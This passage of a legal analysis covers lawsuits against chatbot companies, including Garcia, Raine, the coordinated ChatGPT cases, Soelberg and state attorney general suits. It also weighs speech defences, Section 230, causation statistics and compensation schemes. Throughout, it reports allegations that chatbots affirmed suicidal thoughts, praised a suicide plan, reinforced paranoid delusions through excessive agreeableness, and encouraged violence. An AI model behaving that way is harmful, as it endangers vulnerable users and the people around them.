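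The ruling on Google should matter to any company that supplies models to others. Google argued that it had not made Character.AI. Conway agreed that the app's use of technology similar to Google's published work would not be enough to make Google liable as the maker of a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build its models into the app and had provided computing services tailored to it, so that claim could continue. So could a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. To support the allegation of knowledge, Garcia relied on internal reports in which Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier model. She was using research that a careful company ought to do as evidence of what the company knew, which is the problem Wagner identified in the chemical industry.

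Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The other claims never reached a jury, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the dispute. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, the parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot use the payment to estimate what such a claim is worth.

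No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but warned that such early wins may give claimants false hope about how their cases will end.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, affirmed his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. One of their arguments, Ayanian explains, is that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

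OpenAI disputes what caused Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, summarised by Calvert (2026) in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, the company cites problems he already had and its own safety measures. It says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to respond to his queries about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines, people he trusted and other sources of help.

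Both accounts could be true. ChatGPT could have given a hundred good responses and several very bad ones, and OpenAI's figure doesn't include the total number of responses. If each response to a person in crisis had an independent 1 percent chance of being unsafe, as in the invented example, someone who received 100 responses would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe one. A jury would need to know how many of Adam's messages concerned self-harm, what ChatGPT wrote when it did not direct him to help, and whether the bad replies became more common over time.

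The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that it had built a working safeguard and that Adam had been offered help many times. They also suggest that the system had repeatedly recognised a teenager in danger. His parents can ask why a reasonable company would let the same conversation continue after the tenth or fiftieth referral without trying something else. Under the Hand formula, the relevant precaution would be a stronger response to users who keep returning to the subject, which would affect far fewer people than interrupting everyone whose conversation looks worrying.

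Under the "thin skull" rule, Adam's earlier problems are not a complete defence. But they are relevant to whether he would have died anyway, and his parents have to prove that he would not have.

### The coordinated cases in California

The Raine lawsuit is now one of many. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Adam's father and the bank representing another victim's estate had opposed the petition. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, describes in its *Case Update* suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego about GPT-4o, an older model that also features in much of the research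 on delusions.

Under coordination, one judge oversees the preparation of all the cases, but each claimant still has to prove their own injury. Coordination matters for failure rates because the same internal tests could be evidence in every case. The 33 claimants can also share the cost of hiring experts to analyse how often GPT-4o encouraged suicide, which a single family might struggle to pay.

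*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. News coverage up to that date mentions no ruling on the merits, trial date or verdict. The first question is still whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In December 2025, Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons, filed a separate suit against OpenAI that month in the federal court in San Francisco.

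OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it until the state courts had finished. He refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI was careless or whether the conversations caused either death.

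According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg separated the question of whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death from the question of whether the same model encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He thought the answers might differ.

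A chatbot can be good at detecting suicidal users and bad at detecting that a deluded user has begun to fear his mother, so the rates of these two failures might well differ. Each failure also has its own denominator and safeguards. Adams's legal position differs from her son's too, because she received none of the benefits of his conversations and could not have read a warning. But her heirs may have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its customer. Two courts will now consider the same conversations and could reach inconsistent conclusions about what the company should have foreseen.

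### How much did the company know about the user?

The suits differ in how specific a warning they allege OpenAI had. The least specific kind is a company's general knowledge that some of its users will be in danger or dangerous. Conway relied on roughly that knowledge in *Garcia*.

A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

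The argument is strong against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because nobody can report a plan without knowing who has it. It is much weaker against a claim that the chatbot should not have encouraged the gunman, because a safeguard against encouraging violence works without anyone knowing which user will need it. The court may therefore have to separate the two claims. If nothing in the gunman's messages suggested violence, OpenAI should win on both, since a harmless answer to an ordinary question creates no unreasonable risk.

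A company has more specific notice when the danger appears in one person's messages. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, makes this claim in one of the coordinated cases. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. In late March he began to express suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. The chatbot allegedly described ancient figures such as Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". On 22 April he said he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT helped him. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

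If the family's account of the chats is accurate, almost any human reader would have understood that last request, but probably no one at OpenAI read it. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. This may not matter much for negligence, because the jury can ask what a reasonable company would have set its software to detect. It matters more for punitive damages, which in California require conscious disregard of the danger.

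On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Seven suits filed in April over the shooting accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective chatbot (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company did not tell the police. Thirty more complaints in September, from students, teachers and a principal, accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026).

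Whether a flag should lead to a call to the police depends on how often flags are wrong. Suppose that 100 of the invented chatbot's 100 million weekly users are planning an attack. An automated detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users are planning an attack, and reporting everyone flagged would overwhelm the police and expose thousands of innocent people to investigation.

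If human reviewers read every flagged conversation, dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and missed none of the real plans, about 190 cases a week would remain, and nearly half would be real. At ten minutes per conversation, the work would take about 42 full-time reviewers, which a company of that size can easily afford. A flag can be strong evidence about a person once reviewers have confirmed it, even though the detector's flag alone is weak evidence. The accuracy of OpenAI's flags, and what its staff did after seeing this one, should therefore matter more in the Tumbler Ridge cases than the fact that the account was flagged.

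American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Courts might not extend this rule to chatbot companies, which are not therapists. Claimants can partly avoid this problem by alleging that the chatbot made the user more dangerous, because that claim concerns a risk the company helped create.

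The most specific notice a company can receive is a complaint from a named person about a named user. In a suit over stalking, a woman alleges that she told OpenAI about the man who was harassing her with ChatGPT's help and that it failed to stop him. If she proves that, the company can't rely on the difficulty of finding one dangerous person among hundreds of millions, because she had already identified him. She was also an identifiable potential victim, like the one in *Tarasoff*. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents claimants against OpenAI, describes how a human reviewer restored a man's account after it was flagged over mass-casualty weapons. A jury can judge a decision like that much as it would judge a bank clerk's or a security guard's, without needing a theory about random outputs.

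A large company receives many complaints, and some are malicious. An angry former partner, for example, could use them to have someone's account closed. Reasonable care probably means reading a credible complaint promptly and checking it against the user's conversations, which takes much less work than monitoring everybody.

### Suits by state attorneys general

The attorneys general of several states have filed suits that may not require proof that ChatGPT injured any particular person. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Texas sued soon after. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts.

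The states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly in what it told parents. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reports that the states rely on their consumer protection laws. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, and encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. They also allege that several things made OpenAI look safer than it was, including its nonprofit origins, an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and an app-store rating for ages 12 or 13 and up. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

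In *Garcia*, Megan Garcia had to allege a deceptive act, causation and actual damages to sue under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. A state usually has to show only that the company made a misleading claim that would matter to consumers, and can then ask for penalties and a court order to change the practice. The examples of injured users help to show that the safety claims were false, but the state doesn't have to prove that each user would have been unharmed if the chatbot had behaved differently.

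The failure rate is also central to a suit of this kind, because whether it is misleading to call a chatbot safe depends on how often it fails and whom the statement is meant to reassure. If the invented company used its rate of one failure per million conversations to reassure parents of depressed teenagers, when the relevant rate for those teenagers is 1 in 100, a court could find the statement deceptive even though the figure was correct.

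OpenAI may answer that words like "trustworthy" are ordinary sales talk that no sensible customer takes as a measurable promise. Courts often accept this argument for vague praise, but they are less likely to accept it for specific statements about tests, age limits or parental controls. Companies could respond by saying less about safety, but it would be better if they published their failure rates with the denominators. Penalties in these suits generally go to the state, so a bereaved family would still have to sue for compensation and prove what caused the death.

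### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Character Technologies' broadest defence in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

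Conway reasoned that speech expresses something. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words generated by a language model are expressive in the same way. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision about hateful posts to an AI model.

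Free-speech advocates think this was a mistake. FIRE, a civil liberties group, calls the analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Calvert also believes chatbot output is protected. If he is right, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the claimant could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement, which covers speech intended to produce immediate lawless action and likely to do so. In an earlier commentary for AEI, a think tank, he warned that a final ruling against protection would discourage companies from developing such tools.

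Their best argument is that people who ask a chatbot about abortion, religion or the government have an interest in an uncensored answer, whether or not a human wrote it. A ruling that model output is never speech would let a state ban chatbot output that criticises its governor. Conway's doubts about who is expressing what do not address that danger.

Even if a court protects a chatbot's output as speech, some negligence cases may still go forward. A patient's family can sue a doctor who told the patient to take a fatal dose, even though the doctor only spoke. *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), by the law professor Jane Bambauer, focuses on the duty of care, which allows a more precise answer than asking only whether something is speech. Courts rarely hold that authors and publishers owe a duty of care to the whole reading public. In 1991, for instance, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two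 people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Courts do, however, impose duties on professionals who advise a particular person about his own situation.

A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains in general terms which mushrooms are poisonous, but it comes closer to the adviser when a user describes the mushroom in his kitchen and asks whether to eat it. A duty limited to physical danger in personal exchanges would cover the kinds of cases that have produced most of the lawsuits, without affecting political argument, fiction or general information. Some cases would still be hard, such as a suicidal user who presents his plans as a novel. Some of Garcia's complaints, such as the lack of age checks, did not concern the chatbot's messages, so she could have pursued them even if all of those messages were protected speech.

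### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why social media companies are rarely liable for their users' posts.

Section 230 can defeat even a complaint about a company's own advertising. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while it was full of apps for cryptocurrency scams. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found the claims barred by Section 230 but let the claimants try again. The ruling seems unfavorable to the attorneys general, who also challenge companies' statements about safety.

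The comparison fails because other companies wrote the scam apps, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. OpenAI could reply that its model only recombines text other people wrote, but many human authors do the same, and nobody had published the advice a particular user received before the model produced it. A Section 230 defence is more likely to succeed when a chatbot accurately quotes a website in response to a search. Conway's decision in *Garcia* was not based on Section 230, so it gives other judges no guidance on this point.

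### The argument that ChatGPT is a service

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict product liability claims but can still try to prove negligence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) compares the proceedings' possible importance to that of earlier mass tobacco litigation.

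Conway's compromise, which separates the app's design from the ideas within it, may be hard to apply to these claims. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. A tendency to agree too readily with users also results from how the company trained the model, but it appears only in the model's words. A judge who excluded every claim based on those words would exclude most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

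One way to separate claims about a model's design from claims about the ideas it expresses is to ask whether the claim concerns a single message or a tendency. Suppose one version of a model endorses suicidal plans in 1 percent of crisis conversations and a practicable alternative does so in 0.1 percent. The difference is evidence about the design, even though measuring it requires reading messages. A family that framed its case this way would be asking the jury to compare rates rather than punish an idea. The developer could use the same kind of evidence in its defense if no practicable design would have a lower rate.

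Calling a chatbot a service can also create problems for a company, because it raises the question of which profession's standards the company should meet. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the complaint treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses it of practising law without a licence.

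### What the social media cases show about design claims

Lawyers for injured chatbot users have borrowed much of their approach from cases against social media companies. Courts had long rejected suits about what users posted, so claimants challenged the design of the platforms, including the features that keep children scrolling. Judges disagreed on whether to allow these claims. Conway cited a California state judge who thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, and a federal judge who allowed product claims about particular functions of several platforms.

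Claimants can now get such cases to trial. Jury selection in the first test trial, drawn from thousands of cases in California, began on 27 January 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's lawyers write that a jury has since applied product liability reasoning to an algorithm's design. In a separate case brought by states, a federal judge mostly refused to decide the claims against Meta without a trial and scheduled one for August, as Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. The settlement sets no legal precedent, but Bernard and Hendrix suggest it may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI.

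Section 230 is a weaker obstacle for people suing over chatbots than for those who sued Meta, because the chatbot company's own system produced the harmful words. But chatbot claimants are at a disadvantage because it's much harder for a judge to consider a chatbot's design separately from its answers than an endless feed separately from the posts in it.

Even if plaintiffs win the argument about design, the cause of a particular child's injury can still be disputed. In September 2026, social media companies and teenagers were arguing about whether jurors in the next California trials should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI is making the same kind of argument when it points to the problems Adam Raine had before he died.

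## Can a known failure rate prove what caused one person's injury?

About 8.9 in every 100,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, about 8,900 of the invented chatbot's 100 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it never gave an unsafe response. Its unsafe responses cause another 260 deaths. If a family can show only that their relative used the chatbot and then died by suicide, the chance that the chatbot caused the death is 260 in 9,160, or just under 3 percent.

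Most of those 9,160 people would have used the chatbot within a week of dying simply because they used it every week, so a recent conversation proves very little by itself. ChatGPT's real user base is larger, at 900 million people a week according to *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). At the same suicide rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 220 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

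The background rate is also uncertain. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, only 86 of the 183 countries in its estimates have death records good enough to use directly, and the other 97 account for about 61 percent of suicides. Chatbot users also differ from everyone else in age, income and health. If those differences changed their background rate by 3 percent, that would match the hypothetical chatbot's whole effect. National suicide statistics are therefore unlikely to show whether a chatbot is causing deaths at this rate.

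### General and specific causation

When people can get an illness with or without a particular product, American courts divide factual cause into general causation, which is whether the product can cause that type of injury, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's injury. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) gives the example that showing a mosquito bite can cause a seizure does not show that a bite caused this particular seizure. The claimant has to prove that both general and specific causation are more likely than not.

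Courts often use relative risk to connect the two. This is the risk of injury among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people who were not. If the background risk is r and the relative risk is RR, exposed people have a risk of RR × r. A risk of r would have been there anyway, so the share of their injuries that the exposure caused is

(RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = (RR − 1) / RR.

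A doubling of risk matters when the standard of proof is "more likely than not," because exposure causes more than half of the cases among exposed people when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Supreme Court of Texas gave the example of a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who don't take a drug. If 9 in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, the RR is 1.5 and the drug caused only a third of their cases. If more than 12 in 1,000 get it, the drug is probably responsible for any given case among them.

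The result depends heavily on which people one compares. In an earlier example, 8 of every 1,000 people who received an unsafe response later died by suicide, and 3 of those 8 would have died anyway. The invented chatbot gives 52,000 unsafe responses a year.

| Group | Deaths per year without unsafe responses | Deaths per year with them | Relative risk | Share of deaths caused by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
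| All 100 million users | 8,900 | 9,160 | 1.03 | 2.8% |
| People who received an unsafe response | 156 | 416 | 2.67 | 62.5% |

A family in the second group would pass the test, and a family that knew only that their relative was a user would fail badly. The 62.5 percent depends on how dangerous an unsafe response is to the person who receives it, which nobody has measured, and not on the failure rate. If the chatbot failed twice as often, both death counts in the second row would double and the share would stay the same. But if one unsafe response in 20,000 caused a death, instead of one in 200, the share would be under 2 percent, and if one in 20 did, it would be 94 percent.

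### Objections to the rule of 2

A relative risk is reliable only if the groups being compared are otherwise similar. People who receive unsafe responses may be more unwell than those who receive safe ones, because chatbots are more likely to fail in long and desperate conversations. Some or all of the relative risk of 2.67 could then be due to their illness rather than the unsafe responses.

Even an accurate figure is an average. It could combine people whom the response led to suicide with people who had already decided to die, and a claimant may belong to either group. The formula can also miss deaths that an exposure brings forward. If a response led someone to die in March who would otherwise have died in October, a study that counted deaths over the year would show no increase, although he lost seven months of life. The Texas court itself accepted that a direct link between studies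 and the burden of proof may be too simple.

In a well-known puzzle, a bus injures a man who cannot tell which company it belonged to, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on that evidence, although it is probably responsible. One explanation is that the company would still run 80 percent of the buses if another company's bus had hit him. Sridharan argues that this and other leading explanations fail, because courts do accept statistical evidence in cases about toxic substances. Courts usually also expect the claimant to rule out other plausible causes, such as heavy smoking in a lung cancer case about asbestos.

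Like the bus company's market share, a chatbot's 1 percent failure rate is weak evidence of what caused a particular user's death, because the rate would be the same whether or not the chatbot contributed to the death.

### What studies have found about psychiatric harm

There is little research on general causation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous et al., 2026) found 119 relevant papers, only seven of which focused on delusions or psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez et al., 2026) suggests a plausible mechanism, in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's tendency to agree and to invent facts.

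The best clinical evidence comes from medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to bring on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who had used chatbots for things like recipes. This may mean that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, or that clinicians ask new patients more questions.

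Bergson and colleagues think their figure of 0.013 percent is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because the first figure is the share of patients over more than three years whose notes recorded harm attributed to a chatbot, while the second is the share of users in one week who showed possible signs from any cause.

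A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, mostly by worsening delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that there are many more cases, because many patients never mention their chatbot use or their doctors don't write it down. The team also found patients who used chatbots constructively, and it did not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm.

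Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports sent to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of these. Four reports described suicides. Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and given ChatGPT a memory of past chats. But the survey opened that August, so people may just have reported what had happened to them recently. The reports are unverified, and without a comparison group they can't be used to calculate a relative risk.

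Surveys have comparison groups. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 29 percent higher among daily users of AI. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, it would account for less than a quarter of depression among daily users. Perlis and colleagues note that the results are equally consistent with depressed people using AI more often.

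*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a figure that might help a claimant more. In its survey of young American adults, those with signs of psychosis risk had 2.56 times the odds of using chatbots several times a day. But this is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the relative risk when the outcome is common. Among the heaviest users, 53 of 113 (47 percent) showed signs of psychosis risk, compared with 26 percent of the others. The relative risk is therefore about 1.8, which is below 2. The survey also can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

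Randomised trials would show which way the causation runs, but the existing ones concern milder outcomes than suicide. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to the companion chatbot Replika or to a non-AI activity for three weeks and examined their social lives. Neither was designed to detect suicides. At the global suicide rate, a trial that followed 10,000 people for a year would include fewer than one suicide on average.

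There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing delusion, weaker evidence that they can start one in a healthy person, and almost no statistical evidence about suicide. A claimant who had to prove general causation by showing that the risk doubled would lose today.

### The transcript as evidence

Claimants may not need to show that a chatbot doubled their risk of injury, because a chatbot leaves records that a chemical does not. *Causal Chains and Statistical Links* (Brennan, 1988) explains that scientists understood too little about how cancer develops to say whether a given carcinogen had caused a particular tumour, so they had to rely on statistics. A chat log records what the chatbot wrote, when, and how the user replied.

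The order of messages can be particularly informative. A chatbot may have strengthened a delusion if the user first says that his mother is poisoning him and the chatbot agrees, but it may have supplied the delusion if it was the first to suggest poisoning. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot's answers to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

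A transcript can greatly change the estimated chance that a chatbot caused an injury. Suppose an expert initially sees a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an unsafe response caused a user's death. In the log, the user had given up his suicide plan, the chatbot praised it, and he returned to it within minutes. If this sequence is ten times as likely if the response caused the death as if it did not, the odds become 10 to 4, or a 71 percent chance. The factor of ten is a judgement, but jurors make similar judgements about letters and witnesses. Courts already use such records. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists a British criminal case in which the court saw a Replika chatbot's messages encouraging a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

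Long chat logs are harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people, more than 20,000 each on average. Each side's lawyers could find plenty of passages to quote in a record that long. Harm tends to build up over days or weeks, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, so a family might have to argue that the user would have lived if the chatbot had responded carefully throughout, not only on the last night.

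That is still a claim about something that did not happen. Experts can rerun the model to see how else it might have answered, but they can't test how the user would have reacted to a different answer. The log also leaves out other events in the user's life that may have contributed, such as a lost job, an argument at home or a missed dose of medication.

### Earlier illness and other causes

The company's lawyers will look for other possible causes of the injury. Of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose mania was due to drugs, although a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The 13-year-old had a fever and had gone without sleep, so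 a defence expert could blame an infection.

Another cause does not automatically defeat the claim, because an injury can have several but-for causes. A gas leak and a spark are both causes of an explosion if removing either one would have prevented it. Similarly, a man with bipolar disorder who died after using a chatbot might have lived if the chatbot had been safer or if he had not had the disorder. Experts in chemical cases rule out other causes one by one, but this method suits psychiatric injuries poorly because the illness and the chatbot may have caused the injury together.

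Prior illness can still reduce the damages. If a patient would have spent two months in hospital anyway and spent three because of the chatbot, the company should pay for the third month.

English judges have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof, but probably not in a way that would help someone who blames a chatbot for an injury. *Rethinking Ends and Means in Mass Tort*, by Cassels and Jones, discusses *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), a case about workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos almost always causes. Several employers had carelessly exposed each worker to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres were responsible. The House of Lords held the employers liable because each had increased the risk. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), doctors had given a premature baby too much oxygen, which was one of several possible causes of his eye condition.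 The other possible causes had nothing to do with carelessness, and the Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was to blame. A chatbot case is usually more like *Wilsher*.

### Compensation when nobody can identify the victims

Under the usual rule, a claimant gets full damages if the chance of causation is shown to be more than 50 percent, and nothing otherwise. If courts valued each death at $10 million and had only the statistics to go on, the invented company would have to pay for all 416 deaths that followed unsafe responses, or $4.16 billion a year, although it caused only 260 of them. If one unsafe response in 20,000 caused a death, the company would pay nothing, although it would cause between two and three deaths a year.

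**Proportional recovery** avoids both errors by multiplying each award by the probability of causation. Each of the 416 families would receive $6.25 million, and the company would pay $2.6 billion, the value of the 260 lives. Cassels and Jones favour moving towards this approach in mass claims, where a court can consider all the victims together. Proportional recovery would also pay 156 families whose relatives would have died anyway, and underpay the other 260. Some theorists object that tort law should make a wrongdoer compensate the people it actually harmed. Courts would also need a reliable estimate of the probability, and applying an average would be unfair where a family's transcript makes a much stronger or weaker case.

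**Market-share liability** addresses cases where plaintiffs cannot identify which company made the product that injured them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed claims by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and the women could not find out which had supplied their mothers, so each company could be liable in proportion to its market share. Chatbot users' accounts normally show which company's model they used. The doubt is about whether any chatbot caused the injury, and market shares cannot resolve that.

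**Medical monitoring** claims seek the cost of check-ups for people who have been exposed to a danger but are not yet ill. American states differ on whether to allow these claims without a present injury. A chatbot company could offer a psychiatric appointment to everyone who received an unsafe response. At $500 each, 52,000 appointments would cost $26 million a year, and some might prevent a death. But the company would have to search private conversations to find these people, and some would not want to be contacted.

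**No-fault compensation** replaces lawsuits with a fund or insurance scheme that pays injured people without requiring proof of carelessness. Brennan concluded in 1988 that courts could not resolve claims about hazardous substances fairly or efficiently, and proposed a regulatory scheme instead.

### Logue's proposal

In March 2026, Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposed a no-fault compensation program for physical injuries from AI, such as those involving self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. The companies that make and deploy the AI would pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, however careful they had been. A federal statute would create the program, modeled on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and pay benefits according to a fixed schedule, and victims could no longer bring state tort claims for covered injuries.

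Logue thinks this can work better than negligence under three conditions:

- The company is the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply and will respond to having to pay for it.
- Users will not respond to the cost of injuries, because they misjudge risks and because their health and disability insurers charge them the same whether or not they use risky AI products.
- The remaining risk consists of separate, insurable accidents, so the company can reasonably include the cost of cover in its price.

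He would not apply it to financial advice, because a market crash hurts everybody at once and AI companies would end up insuring investments they can't control. He would rely on existing tort and fiduciary duties there instead.

The invented chatbot clearly meets the first condition, since its developer can improve the model for every user at once. It probably meets the second too, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to compare the safety records of chatbots. The third is less certain. Suicides are separate events, and the total is insurable at $26 per user per year for 260 deaths. But a bad update can triple the deaths in a week, and an insurer that covered several companies using the same model would face all their claims at the same time.

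The greatest difficulty with a no-fault system is that claimants must still prove causation, even though they no longer have to prove carelessness. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the injury obviously arises from the car's use. When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the agency would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death, just as a court would. Paying for every suicide among users would cost $91.6 billion a year, or $916 per user, and about 97 percent of the money would go to families whose loss the chatbot did not cause. A workable scheme would have to require more specific evidence, such as a transcript containing an unsafe response shortly before the death.

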